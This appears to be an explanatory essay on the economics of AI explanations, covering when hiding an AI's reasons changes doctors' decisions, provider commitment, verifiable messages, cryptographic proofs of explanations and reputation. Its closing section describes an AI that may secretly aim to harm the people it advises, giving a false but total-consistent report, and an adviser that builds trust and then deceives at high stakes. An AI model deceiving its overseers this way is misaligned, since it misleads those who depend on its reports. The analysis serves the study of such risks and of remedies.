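Hiding the reasons triples the number of times the first doctor follows the AI. It backfires with the second doctor, who suspects that the AI is merely reading the evidence differently. Without the reasons, she also suspects this in the five cases where the AI detected something she had missed. A provider that wants its advice followed would therefore want to know how observant its users are, or at least how observant they believe they are.

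Li and colleagues compare an AI that shows its reasons with one that doesn't. A provider that could choose case by case whether to show them would do better than with either. For the second doctor, it could withhold the reasons in all 5 attention cases and 15 of the 20 comprehension cases, and show them in the other 5. If she knew this policy, she would put the probability of illness at exactly 0.5 whenever the reasons were missing, and would follow 20 recommendations. She would be right in 13 of the 25 cases, no more than if she had ignored the AI. This is the vendor's best policy from the previous section, with missing reasons in place of the "strong evidence" panel.

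### When hiding reasons improves decisions

Both doctors in the table make more mistakes when the reasons are hidden. Li and colleagues find that this holds generally in their model unless something else is distorting the expert's decisions. An expert who sees the AI's signals can ignore them and respond only to the recommendation, so the extra information can't hurt her if she only wants to be right.

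Experts often have other goals too, and Li and colleagues consider *career concerns*, meaning that a doctor wants to look competent. If she changes her diagnosis after the AI openly shows a comprehension difference, she admits that it understands the evidence better than she does. To avoid this, she may stand by a diagnosis she thinks is probably wrong. If the AI gives no reasons, a colleague who sees her change her mind can't tell whether she misjudged the evidence or overlooked a detail. This protects her reputation, which makes good advice easier to accept.

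Suppose, with invented numbers, that a less skilled doctor thinks the AI is right with posterior probability 0.8 after an attention difference and 0.6 after a comprehension difference, and that the two are equally common. She should follow the AI in both cases. But suppose also that a right decision adds 1 to her payoff and being known to have misjudged the evidence subtracts 0.3. After a comprehension difference, following the AI gives her 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and refusing gives her 0.4, so she refuses. She is right in 80% of the attention cases and 40% of the comprehension cases, or 60% overall.

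If the reasons are hidden and observers think each kind of disagreement equally likely, changing her mind lowers her payoff by only 0.15. Following the AI now gives her 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, against 0.3 for refusing. She therefore always follows it and is right in 70% of cases, as often as she would be if she saw the reasons and nobody was watching.

This argument depends on how employers and colleagues judge each kind of mistake. The example treats an oversight as forgivable and a misjudgement as embarrassing. In a job where an oversight is the more serious failure, such as screening scans, the ambiguity might offer much less protection. The argument also suggests a different remedy, showing the reasons to the doctor but not to the people who assess her. She would then have the information without the embarrassment, provided she trusted that her assessors would not see it.

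Hiding reasons can also improve accuracy if it leads experts to gather more evidence themselves. Li and colleagues support this only with an example, in which the AI has almost no attention skill, so the effect is possible but hardly justifies opaque tools in general.

### If the AI can raise false alarms

The main result depends on attention errors being misses. Li and colleagues note that the ranking reverses if the errors are false positives, meaning that an observer sometimes sees an abnormality that isn't there but never overlooks a real one.

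A doctor who saw no shadow can then be sure that there is none. If the AI recommends treatment because it detected a shadow, that is a false alarm and she will dismiss it. An attention difference now never persuades her, but a comprehension difference still does if her comprehension skill is low enough. Without reasons, she must always allow for a false alarm. Suppose she puts the probability of illness at 0.6 after a comprehension difference and at 0.1 after a false alarm, and the two are equally common. Without reasons, her average is 0.35 and she never follows the AI, whereas with reasons she follows it half of the time.

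The same reasoning suggests that the direction of the advice matters. Under the original assumption of misses, a doctor may find a shadow and want to treat while the AI advises against it. If they disagree because of an attention difference, the AI has missed the shadow and the doctor knows that its advice is wrong. A provider that wants less treatment, such as the insurer mentioned earlier, would then prefer to show reasons in the comprehension cases, so that doctors don't attribute its advice to an oversight. Whether withholding reasons helps to persuade therefore depends on whether the user suspects that the mistake is her own or the AI's.

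Real detection software makes both kinds of error, and so do doctors. A marked shadow is therefore evidence, but not conclusive evidence, and the doctor would want to look at the spot again. She can do that only if the AI shows her where it is.

### Evidence from drug dosing and stock allocation

Li and colleagues cite two empirical findings as consistent with their model. One comes from an experiment on drug recommendations that Clement and colleagues published in 2024. An early report, Clement's *Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence-Aided Immunosuppression Decisions* (2020), describes the responses of 191 kidney transplant clinicians, who had worked in transplant medicine for an average of nearly 11 years. They chose doses of tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for several patient cases. Simulated AI recommendations roughly halved the number of dose adjustments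 they made, while following every recommendation would have reduced it to zero. Telling the clinicians how confident the AI was, or explaining its reasoning, did not affect their trust in it.

The report describes no difference in either direction, which counts against the idea that reasons always make advice more persuasive but doesn't show that hiding them works better. The model could fit this result, since hiding reasons should win over some experts and lose others, and the two effects could cancel out across a mixed group. The simpler theory that these clinicians didn't care about the reasons could fit it too. Most of them also chose a dose between the AI's recommendation and the one they would have picked without it, a compromise that isn't available to someone deciding whether to treat.

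The other finding is from a field experiment with employees who decide how many products a fashion company sends to each of its stores. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report that when these employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from an uninterpretable algorithm than from an interpretable one that performed about as well. They also did their job better with the uninterpretable one.

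The two algorithms differed in more than whether their reasons were hidden, though. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes both, which were used at Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. The interpretable one was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other used machine learning on 16 weeks of data, together with information such as promotions and holidays. The employees also knew that their peers had helped to develop and test the second one. They may have trusted it because of their colleagues, or because it took account of things they hadn't considered. The latter would fit the attribution effect quite well, but the experiment can't separate it from the other explanations.

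DeStefano and colleagues offer two explanations of their own, based on 31 interviews with 14 employees. They are peer influence and "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the processes behind it. According to Brown, employees made up stories to connect the interpretable algorithm's inputs with its outputs, and then overruled it. This led to more frequent stockouts and lower revenue.

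Overconfidence is a different mechanism from the one in the model, where experts judge their own skill correctly, but the earlier formula shows how it could produce a similar pattern. If a doctor is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time, she thinks an 80%-accurate AI has a 31% chance of being right when they differ over the critical feature. The true figure is 63%. She therefore overrules the AI when she should defer to it, and hiding its reasons might prevent this. The Tapestry result supports the broad claim that people can resist advice more when they see the reasons for it, but it provides little evidence about whether they do so for the reason Li and colleagues propose.

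Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision*, clinicians gave an AI's advice more weight when it came with explanations. But MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians diagnosing skin disease did best with the prediction alone. To test the attribution effect itself, researchers would have to give people identical recommendations with and without reasons, and record whether each disagreement arose from something the person had missed or from a different reading of the same evidence.

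## Whether the provider can promise and whether the user can check

The vendor's best policy leaves half of the healthy patients without a "strong evidence" panel. But when one of those patients comes in, the vendor would gain a treatment by showing the panel anyway. The policy works only if something stops the vendor from doing that, as the calculations so far have assumed. Without this assumption, the outcome depends heavily on whether the doctor can check the vendor's statements.

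### A promise that binds some of the time

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) varies the strength of the promise within a single model and tests that model in a laboratory. In the running example, the vendor announces an explanation policy and can secretly replace it after learning whether the patient is ill. The announced policy produces the explanation with probability ρ (rho), and the secret one produces it otherwise. The doctor knows ρ and the announced policy, but not which policy produced the explanation she sees. You can think of ρ as the chance that the vendor gets no opportunity to cheat, or that it is the kind of vendor that wouldn't.

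The model has two versions, with different rules for messages. If messages are unverifiable, the vendor can show any panel for any patient. If they are verifiable, it can only prove the patient's true condition, ill or healthy, or stay silent. At ρ = 0, the unverifiable version is cheap talk and the verifiable version is disclosure. At ρ = 1, both lead to the same decisions as Bayesian persuasion.

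### Babbling

When messages are unverifiable and ρ = 0, no message can persuade the doctor, an outcome economists call *babbling*. If she treated whenever she saw "strong evidence", the vendor would show that panel for every patient. The panel would then carry no information, so her posterior would stay at 1/3 and she wouldn't treat. The same argument applies to any other panel.

A partly binding promise can help. The most convincing policy the vendor can announce is to show the panel for ill patients only. The secret policy still shows it for everyone, so healthy patients get it with probability 1 − ρ, and

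P(ill | "strong evidence") = (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − ρ))

This reaches her threshold of 1/2 when ρ = 1/2. At lower values of ρ, the panel may still shift her beliefs (at ρ = 0.4 it can raise her estimate to 45%), but it never changes what she does.

When ρ is above 1/2, the vendor announces a policy that gives the panel to some healthy patients. It wants half of all healthy patients to get the panel in total, so it announces a share x such that ρx + (1 − ρ) = 1/2. At ρ = 0.8, x is 3/8. This is lower than the 1/2 it would announce under full commitment, to make up for the cheating that the doctor expects. She treats 2/3 of her patients, as she would if the promise were perfect, so a promise that holds half of the time is worth as much to this vendor as one that always holds.

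### Unravelling

When messages are verifiable and ρ = 0, the vendor proves illness whenever it can, because proof guarantees a treatment. The doctor can then infer from silence that a patient is healthy, and so always learns whether the patient is ill.

The argument takes more steps when there are many grades of case. Suppose that patients' probabilities of illness are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that the doctor orders more sessions of a treatment when her estimate is higher. If the vendor never showed a figure, she would assume 50% for everyone, so the vendor would gain by showing every figure above 50%. The patients without a figure would then average 25%, so the vendor would gain by showing every figure above 25% too. That would lower the average to 12.5%, and so on until the doctor took a missing figure to mean 0%. This is *unravelling*, which Grossman and Milgrom established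 in their disclosure models.

A binding promise lets the vendor stop this process. In the two-state example, it can announce that it will stay silent about all the ill patients, which makes silence a good sign. When it gets the chance to revise, however, it proves illness for the ill and stays silent about the healthy. Even if it announces silence for ill patients only,

P(ill | silence) = (1/3 × ρ) / (1/3 × ρ + 2/3 × (1 − ρ))

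which reaches 1/2 only when ρ = 2/3. Below that the doctor doesn't treat after silence, the vendor might as well prove illness, and everything comes out. Above it, the vendor can start adding healthy patients to the silent group (a quarter of them in the announced policy at ρ = 0.8).

The two cut-offs differ because a vendor with nothing to lose by telling the truth is assumed to tell it. A revising vendor could get ill patients treated either by staying silent or by offering proof. If it stayed silent, pooling would be possible from ρ = 1/2 here too. Both cut-offs rise for a more demanding user, to 5/6 and 6/7 for a doctor who treats only when the posterior is at least 3/4.

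This is how the doctor fares under each rule, as ρ rises:

| ρ | Treated, unverifiable | Right decisions, unverifiable | Treated, verifiable | Right decisions, verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 67% | 60% | 73% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

More commitment by the provider makes explanations more informative when the user cannot verify them and less informative when the user can. Fréchette and colleagues measure informativeness by the correlation between the state and the user's action. As commitment increases, this correlation rises from 0 to 1/2 for unverifiable explanations and falls from 1 to 1/2 for verifiable ones.

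When the doctor can't check what the vendor shows her, the promise doesn't improve her own score, because the vendor uses all of the extra trust to sell treatments. When she can check, a strong promise leaves her worse off than no promise at all. This is an extreme case, since the vendor cares only about the number of treatments.

### What a user can check in an AI explanation

AI explanations usually mix claims the user can check with claims they can't. If a lender's software tells an applicant that it refused them because their income is 21,000 a year, the applicant can check the income against their file, but not whether it was the reason for the refusal. A doctor can likewise look up a blood value that a diagnostic tool quotes, or look for a shadow where the tool has marked one on a scan. But nothing in the patient's record could show that the tool was wrong to give the blood value an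 importance score of 0.4, or to write that the value "strongly suggests" disease.

The model therefore predicts that, without a credible promise, an explanation's importance scores and written reasons will have little influence on a sceptical user, but the tool will quote every fact it can because she would take a missing one as bad news. She can only draw that inference if she knows which facts the tool could have quoted. A doctor who doesn't know whether the tool had access to last year's scan can't infer much if the tool doesn't mention it.

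### True statements that are too vague

Verifiability also protects the user less when the vendor can make true but vague statements. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study a sender who already knows the state and can send any message that contains the truth, but not necessarily the whole truth. They point out that the classic unravelling argument depends on the receiver responding to every small improvement in the news. When the receiver only decides yes or no, a sender with a strong case may be willing to send the same message as senders with weaker cases.

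In the earlier example, the doctor treats a patient if she thinks the probability is at least 0.7, and the vendor's best policy is to send the same message about every patient above 0.4. If the vendor can't commit to a policy but the doctor can check its statements, it says "the probability is at least 0.4" whenever this is true, and she treats all of those patients. The vendor gains nothing by being more precise about a patient at 0.9, whom she treats anyway, and it can't make the statement about a patient at 0.3 because she could check that it was false. The vendor therefore gets the same payoff as with full commitment, and the doctor again gains nothing from the tool.

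Titova and Zhang prove that verifiability can always replace commitment in this way when there are two actions and a continuous range of states. It can't do so in the example where patients are either ill or healthy, because the best policy there requires a coin toss for each healthy patient, and a vendor that knows the patient is healthy would always report whichever outcome it prefers.

Full disclosure, like pooling, is an equilibrium if the doctor assumes the worst case that each vague statement allows. If she reads "at least 0.4" as 0.4, the vendor has to show her the figure for anyone above 0.7. A rule that the tool must give either the exact figure or none would have the same effect, because the doctor would not treat patients without a figure. If she did, the vendor would withhold it for everyone below 0.7, and that group would average at most 0.5 even if it also included all the stronger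 cases.

*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) considers promises by either side. In its model, each state comes with a set of evidence that the sender can show or withhold but not forge, and the receiver wants to make the right yes-or-no decision. A sender who can commit may do arbitrarily many times better than one who can't. The babbling vendor, for example, goes from no treatments to 2/3 of patients. The receiver can commit instead, by announcing which evidence she will accept. For example, a hospital might tell its doctors to treat only when the tool displays a probability of at least 0.7.

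Hoefer and colleagues build on Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's result that the receiver's best rule is also an equilibrium without commitment. The hospital would have no reason to abandon its rule later, so no one needs to enforce it, but this isn't true of the vendor's best policy.

Finding a good policy for the sender or a good rule for the receiver may be difficult, though. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can come close to the sender's best policy in general. The sender's problem becomes easy if the sender is always allowed to stay silent. The receiver can get at least half of the best possible score by always accepting or always refusing, whichever is better, and in general no fast algorithm can guarantee much more.

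### What would count as a promise

A provider could publish its explanation method, lock the code that applies it, or open its logs to inspection. Publishing the method does little on its own. If a vendor states that it uses LIME with certain settings, that is a policy in the theory's sense, but the doctor can't tell whether the vendor followed it for her patient.

Cryptography can lock in the code without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank publishes a string that commits it to its model's weights, and optionally to the settings of its explanation method, while keeping them secret. With each decision, the bank sends the customer an explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof* that it ran the agreed method on the locked model. Such a proof shows that a computation was correct without exposing its private inputs. The system chooses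 LIME's random samples by combining a random number that the bank fixed beforehand with one that the customer supplies, so the bank can't rerun the method until it gets a convenient answer.

On a server with 64 processors, a proof for standard LIME on a small neural network took at most 90 seconds to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a similar cryptographic commitment to show that an output came from the model the provider committed to, with a small chance of error.

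These systems push ρ towards 1, but they don't restrict what the provider commits to. A bank could search for the model and settings that produce the most convenient explanations, commit to those, and pass every check. This is what a sender does in Bayesian persuasion. The user also needs to know what the fixed policy is. If the settings stay secret, a doctor can verify from the proof that the vendor applies the same rule to all patients, but not how many healthy patients the rule pools with the ill. She would have to learn that from experience, and reputation can also replace a formal promise through such experience.

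Full logs would let an inspector compare each explanation with the announced policy, but providers may prefer to publish summary figures, such as the share of patients who got each panel. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) works out when such figures are enough. It calls a policy *credible* if the sender can't gain by switching to another policy that sends each message as often as the original does.

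In the running example, "strong evidence" appears for eight patients in twelve, four ill and four healthy. If the vendor showed it for all twelve, the total would give it away. But it could show the panel for the eight healthy patients and none of the ill ones, and the total would still be eight. Whether it wants to depends on which patients it prefers to treat:

- If it earns the same from every treatment, it gains nothing from the swap. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible for a sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action.
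- If it earns more from treating ill patients, it would lose by swapping, and the policy is credible. Their example is a school that wants all its graduates to find jobs, but its able ones most of all.
- If it earns more from treating healthy patients, perhaps because they have fewer complications, it will swap. The doctor foresees this, and the panel loses its meaning.

One example of a sender who would swap is a used-car dealer who wants to sell every car but loses less by parting with a bad one. Nothing this dealer says about a car's quality is credible, so buyers who need good news before buying never buy. If prices adjust to what buyers believe, a dealer who could commit to a policy would maximise profit by revealing the quality of every car. But if buyers can check only the totals, the dealer can't credibly reveal anything. So even a provider that wants to be open can be worse off if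 it can make only a weak promise.

For a vendor that earns the same from every treatment, published totals are a simple substitute for full logs, but perhaps a fragile one. Such a vendor has no incentive either way to swap patients, so if accurate diagnosis cost it anything, it could save money by handing out the eight panels at random.

### Persuading without any promise

The vendor in these examples already knows the state. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) considers a sender that has to learn it by experimenting in private. The sender can run one or more experiments without the receiver knowing how many, and it shows her only the results it chooses. She can verify whatever it shows, including the design of the experiment. An AI tool that runs several analyses of a case and presents one of them would fit this description. The sender can still get its full-commitment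 payoff.

Their example translates easily to the doctor with a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2. Suppose that after every analysis there is a 50% chance that the tool can run another. Each analysis comes out positive for all ill patients and for a third of the healthy ones, independently each time. The tool runs as many as it can and shows a single positive result if it has one. A healthy patient escapes only if every analysis is negative, which has probability

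1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (2/3)² + 1/8 × (2/3)³ + … = 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

So a positive result appears for all ill patients and half of the healthy ones, as under the vendor's best policy. Taken at face value, it would mean a 60% chance of illness, but the doctor allows for analyses she may not have seen, lowers the estimate to 50%, and treats. If the tool showed her a weaker kind of analysis, she would be suspicious and refuse to treat, so showing one would gain nothing. Selective reporting doesn't fool her, but the vendor can still achieve its best result by using a stricter test than it would if she knew there had been only one analysis.

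The result requires the receiver to have a response that the sender likes no better than any outcome of its best policy. Such a response always exists when the sender wants the same action in every state. The sender must also always be able to run at least one experiment. In this example, if the tool sometimes has no evidence, some ill patients go untreated and the vendor can't quite reach its full-commitment payoff. The shortfall is proportional to how often the tool has no evidence.

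Arieli and Stewart show that this equilibrium exists, but they don't show that a vendor and a doctor would reach it. The doctor has to know how many analyses the tool is likely to run, and a doctor who took the tool's result at face value would be too confident. Still, their finding weakens the common objection that Bayesian persuasion is irrelevant when providers can't make binding promises.

### Policies simple enough to announce

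A simple policy is also easier to promise and to check. No one can tell from a single case whether a vendor showed the panel to a random half of healthy patients. Even a policy without randomness can be awkward to announce, as *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a school that grades students.

In one example, a school grades students whose marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A top firm hires students whose expected mark is at least 80, and a second firm hires those whose expected mark is at least 40. The school gets 1 for each student hired by the top firm and 0.9 for each hired by the second. Its best policy gives an A to everyone above 77.5 or below 2.5 and a B to the rest, though no school could defend giving its worst students an A. The A students then average exactly 80 and the B students exactly 40, so everyone finds a job and the school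 gets an average of 0.925 per student.

Chen and colleagues call a policy *explainable* if it divides the range into consecutive intervals and reveals only which interval a case falls in. The term describes the disclosure policy, not the AI model, so a tool that reports "low", "medium" or "high" risk has an explainable policy even if nobody understands how it calculates the risk.

The restriction barely reduces the school's payoff. Giving an A from 80 upwards and a B below yields 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The best interval policy always gives the provider at least half of what it could get from an unrestricted policy with the same number of messages. The proof relies on the fact that some optimal policy divides the range into intervals and uses at most two messages in each. An interval policy can always keep the more valuable message of each pair, and so at least half the value.

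When cases are spread evenly, an interval policy's guarantee rises to two thirds of the unrestricted payoff. Chen and colleagues proved this, but their general proof allowed the policy extra messages. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) showed in *No Extra Signals Needed* that the policy doesn't need the extra messages if there are at least three messages, but that with only two the guarantee stays at half. If cases have m dimensions, such as age and blood pressure, and the policy divides them into convex regions, the worst-case guarantee falls to 1/(m + 1).

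All of these figures measure what the provider keeps and leave out the user's gain. The vendor that pools every patient above 0.4 already uses an interval policy, so it would lose nothing under a rule requiring one, and the doctor would still get no benefit from the tool. The rule would make the cut-off easy to state and audit, but someone would still have to raise it to 0.7 to help the doctor.

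## What repeated use and reputation can enforce

Doctors use the same diagnostic tool many times, and they often find out later whether a patient was ill. A doctor who learns that an explanation misled her may ignore the next one. That risk gives the vendor a reason to be accurate even if it has promised nothing and she can't check an explanation when she receives it.

### Honesty for the sake of future sales

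Suppose the vendor in the running example advises on a long series of patients. As before, a third of them are ill, the vendor knows which ones, and it can show any panel for any patient. The doctor learns whether each patient was ill before the next one arrives. She trusts "strong evidence" until the vendor shows it for a healthy patient, and then never trusts it again. Her threat is credible because once she ignores the panels, the vendor has no reason to make them informative, so she has no reason to start using them again.

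The vendor's *discount factor*, δ (delta), is the value it puts on a treatment in the next case compared with one now. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next case. An honest vendor sells treatment only to the ill, which is 1/3 of a treatment per case on average. When a healthy patient comes in, a false panel would gain it one treatment now and lose it 1/3 of a treatment in every later case. It therefore stays honest if

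1/3 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1/3 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

This is the same as δ/3 ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 3/4. At exactly 3/4, all future cases together are worth as much to the vendor as three present ones. The vendor would expect one of those three patients to be ill, so it gains as much from a lie as it loses.

*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) uses the general version of this condition, δ ≥ 1/(1 + prior). Honesty is harder to sustain when illness is rare, because an honest vendor then sells little and has little to lose. If one patient in a hundred is ill, the vendor must give all future cases together at least a hundred times the weight of the current one.

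Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of incentive. In a joint-investment experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders with private information passed up chances to give profitable advice in order to protect their credibility.

### Why pooling earns the vendor no more than honesty

If the vendor could bind itself to a policy, it would show the panel for a random half of the healthy patients and sell treatment to two thirds of all patients. The doctor can't enforce that policy with the same threat, because the policy produces some false panels, so a single false panel doesn't prove that the vendor broke it. If she never punished false panels, the vendor would show the panel for everyone. The vendor will give up a sale to some healthy patients only if each false panel costs it as much later as it earns now. Those penalties use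 up the whole profit from pooling.

The proof is short. Let V be the highest average payoff per case that the vendor can get in any equilibrium, with a weight of 1 − δ on the present case and δ on the future. In the first case, at least one explanation that the vendor gives for healthy patients must leave the doctor unwilling to treat. Otherwise her posterior would always be at least 1/2, and her posteriors have to average 1/3. Since the vendor is willing to give that explanation, no other would earn it more. With a healthy patient it therefore gets nothing now and at most V per case afterwards. With an ill patient it gets at most one treatment now and V per case afterwards. So

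V ≤ 1/3 × [(1 − δ) + δV] + 2/3 × δV = (1 − δ)/3 + δV

which gives V ≤ 1/3, the payoff from honesty.

This adapts an argument by Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, about a player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom cares only about the present. If the player has to randomise, she must be equally willing to take every action she might choose, so she can't earn more than the least profitable of them allows. In one of their examples, the player could earn 3 if her opponents saw the probabilities she uses, but earns at most 2 if they see only her actions. Making her more patient doesn't raise this limit, although the limit disappears if she doesn't discount the future at all.

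In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) study an online seller with the same numbers as the running example. Once the penalties are subtracted, the seller can earn the same 1/3 from any degree of pooling that buyers would accept, while buyers do best with no pooling. Honesty is therefore the natural arrangement, but it isn't guaranteed, because there is also an equilibrium in which buyers ignore the seller from the start.

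The seller does worse if buyers' reviews are sometimes wrong. If a review matches the true quality with probability p, an honest seller's best average payoff is

(2p − 1)/(3p)

which is 0.30 when 90% of reviews are right and 0.11 when 60% are. Buyers have to react to bad reviews to keep the seller honest, so they also punish it for reviews that are mistaken.

Reputation can't enforce randomisation, but some pooling policies don't involve any. Best and Quigley prove that, in all but exceptional cases, a patient sender can match its commitment payoff if and only if users observe the state perfectly afterwards and the best policy involves no randomising. The vendor that gave the same message for every patient with a probability above 0.4 had such a policy. If it broke the rule for one patient below 0.4, it would gain one treatment but lose the treatment of 60% of later patients, so it would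 keep to the rule if the future were worth at least 1.7 cases. Under full disclosure, doctors treat only 30% of patients, so the future would have to be worth at least 3.3 cases for the vendor to keep disclosing fully. In this example, reputation supports pooling more easily than full disclosure because the vendor has more to lose.

Doctors would need to see the tool's original probabilities afterwards to enforce that rule. A patient's later health isn't enough, since a patient the tool put at 0.45 who turns out to be healthy looks the same as a healthy patient it put at 0.1.

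### Records that help the vendor

Best and Quigley also describe a simple way to make random pooling enforceable, which they call a *coin and cup*. Before each case, the vendor tosses a coin that the doctor sees only after she has decided. If the patient is healthy, the vendor shows "strong evidence" after heads and the other panel after tails. When the doctor decides, "strong evidence" means an even chance of illness, as under the vendor's best policy. Afterwards she sees both the coin and the patient's condition, so "strong evidence" for a healthy patient after tails proves that the vendor broke the rule.

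A vendor that follows this rule never suffers a penalty and sells treatment to two thirds of patients. In software, a log of the random numbers behind each explanation could serve as the coin. The log would make the vendor more accountable, but only for following a policy that doesn't benefit the doctor.

Best and Quigley propose a *review aggregator* to handle mistaken reviews, a problem the coin doesn't solve. This service collects the reviews and shows buyers only a rating of "good" or "bad". A good rating lasts for a long series of cases, after which the service tests whether the seller's messages and the reviews fit a target policy. A seller that passes keeps its good rating, and one that fails gets a bad rating for a fixed period, during which buyers ignore the seller. Mistaken reviews average out over a long series, so a seller that follows the policy rarely fails.

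Buyers must not see the individual reviews or know when the next test is due. A seller with few bad reviews so far can get away with recommending everything for a while, and a buyer who knew this would stop listening. A buyer who sees only the rating has to judge the seller by its average behaviour. Best and Quigley prove that a patient seller can then get arbitrarily close to its full-commitment payoff. *Persuasion for the long run*, the published version of their paper, also concludes that coarse summaries can support Bayesian persuasion where a fully public record often leads to punishments that reduce payoffs.

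Who benefits depends on the share of bad reviews that the service tolerates. If 90% of reviews are right, an honest seller gets bad reviews for 10% of its "buy" recommendations. A service that tolerates slightly more than 10% therefore enforces near-honesty, while one that tolerates almost 50% enforces the seller's favourite policy. In Best and Quigley's model of a platform that takes a share of sellers' gains, the platform is stricter when customers are quicker to leave than sellers are. If reviews are almost perfect, the platform benefits sellers but harms customers, who could have had near-honesty without it.

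Best and Quigley apply the idea to a 2002 rule that made US brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. Studies they cite found that "buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 51% almost immediately, and to 42% by the following year, while prices began to react more strongly to each one. This fits the prediction that a summary record makes advice more credible, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

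A tool's vendor could also publish how often it shows each panel. In Lin and Liu's one-off setting, such totals were enough to make the vendor's policy credible, but they may not be enough when the vendor is impatient. Best and Quigley point out that a seller allowed a fixed number of "buy" messages, with no check on outcomes, would send them all to the first customers, whatever the quality of the goods.

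### A reputation for limited dishonesty

The analysis so far has assumed that doctors are certain the vendor does whatever is most profitable. Suppose instead that they see some chance, however small, that the vendor is bound to a fixed explanation policy, perhaps by its managers' scruples. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) shows that a patient player can use such doubts to earn nearly as much as it could by committing publicly. If the vendor keeps behaving as if it were bound to the policy, doctors will come to expect that behaviour from what they observe, and the delay matters little to a patient vendor.

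For example, the bound type might show the panel for 45% of healthy patients. Doctors who knew this would put the probability of illness at 0.53 when they saw the panel, so they would treat every patient it was shown for, or 63% of all patients. Mathevet and colleagues' version of the theorem implies that a sufficiently patient vendor that isn't bound earns at least about 0.63 in every equilibrium, almost twice the honest payoff. If it copies the bound type, doctors make the right decision for 70% of patients, compared with 67% without the tool. Reputation can therefore support persuasion instead of ending it, depending on what kinds of vendor doctors think possible.

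The earlier proof fails here because the vendor's prospects now depend on its reputation. When the vendor shows "no strong evidence" for a healthy patient, doctors think it somewhat more likely to be the bound type, and a false panel makes them think this less likely. A better reputation improves the vendor's prospects, which can make up for the treatment lost today, so doctors no longer have to punish the vendor by ignoring it.

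Mathevet and colleagues use proofs and computation to work out how the vendor would manage its reputation in its preferred equilibrium. When its reputation is very high, the vendor exploits this by recommending treatment for everyone, and doctors still comply. For example, a doctor who is 95% sure that she faces the 45% type should treat even if she knows that any other vendor would show the panel every time, because her posterior is still 0.51. When its reputation is moderate, the vendor misleads at random, and the change in its reputation is enough to discipline it. When its reputation is low, a false panel must also trigger wasteful punishment.

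The vendor misleads more often than the bound type would, so its reputation tends towards zero in the long run. If the vendor is patient and imitates a type close to the ideal, this decline can take so long that it barely affects the vendor's total payoff.

A bound type can also be too close to the ideal. If it misleads almost as often as doctors will tolerate, doctors can hardly tell it from an ordinary vendor, so an honest panel does little for the vendor's reputation. For any fixed level of patience, a type close enough to the ideal leaves the vendor with little more than the honest payoff unless its reputation is already extremely high. In computations with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the sender did better at most levels of reputation by imitating a type that lied in 20% of unfavourable cases than one that lied in 30%.

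### Doubt about whose interests the system serves

Users may also be unsure whether the system is on their side. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. An adviser with hostile motives builds credibility by being accurate and useful, then deceives when it has the most to gain. A long record of good advice is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the stakes are unusually high. If a vendor earns 20 times as much from one rare therapy as from an ordinary treatment, its future business has to be worth 60 ordinary cases, instead of three, to keep it honest about that therapy.

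In Sobel's model, a lie can expose a hostile adviser. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as a financial journalist who could profit by misleading readers. Because any wrong forecast might be an honest mistake, a dishonest adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out.

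Diagnostic tools also make honest mistakes, so a doctor may need many cases to detect a manipulated one. Suppose that a tool normally flags 10% of healthy patients by mistake, and that a vendor that wants more treatments raises this to 15%. A doctor who initially considers the two rates equally likely would typically need the outcomes of about 240 healthy patients to become 95% sure that her tool has the higher rate. If the rates were 1% and 1.5%, she would need about 2,700.

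In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI that may want either to help or to harm the person it advises. A designer knows that 40% of patients need a treatment. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. Suppose the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need it. A helpful AI reports this, and the designer treats the right people. A harmful AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. The false report agrees with the known total, since two thirds of 60% is 40%, but it leads the designer to treat only people who don't need it.

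Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI learns only an attribute that singles out 1% of them, it can cause unnecessary treatment for at most that 1%. It can't make a convincing case for treating the other 99%, because at most about a quarter of them could need it. This protection weakens when about half of all patients need treatment, since the AI could then make a case for treating either group. The designer also gives up most of what a helpful AI could contribute.

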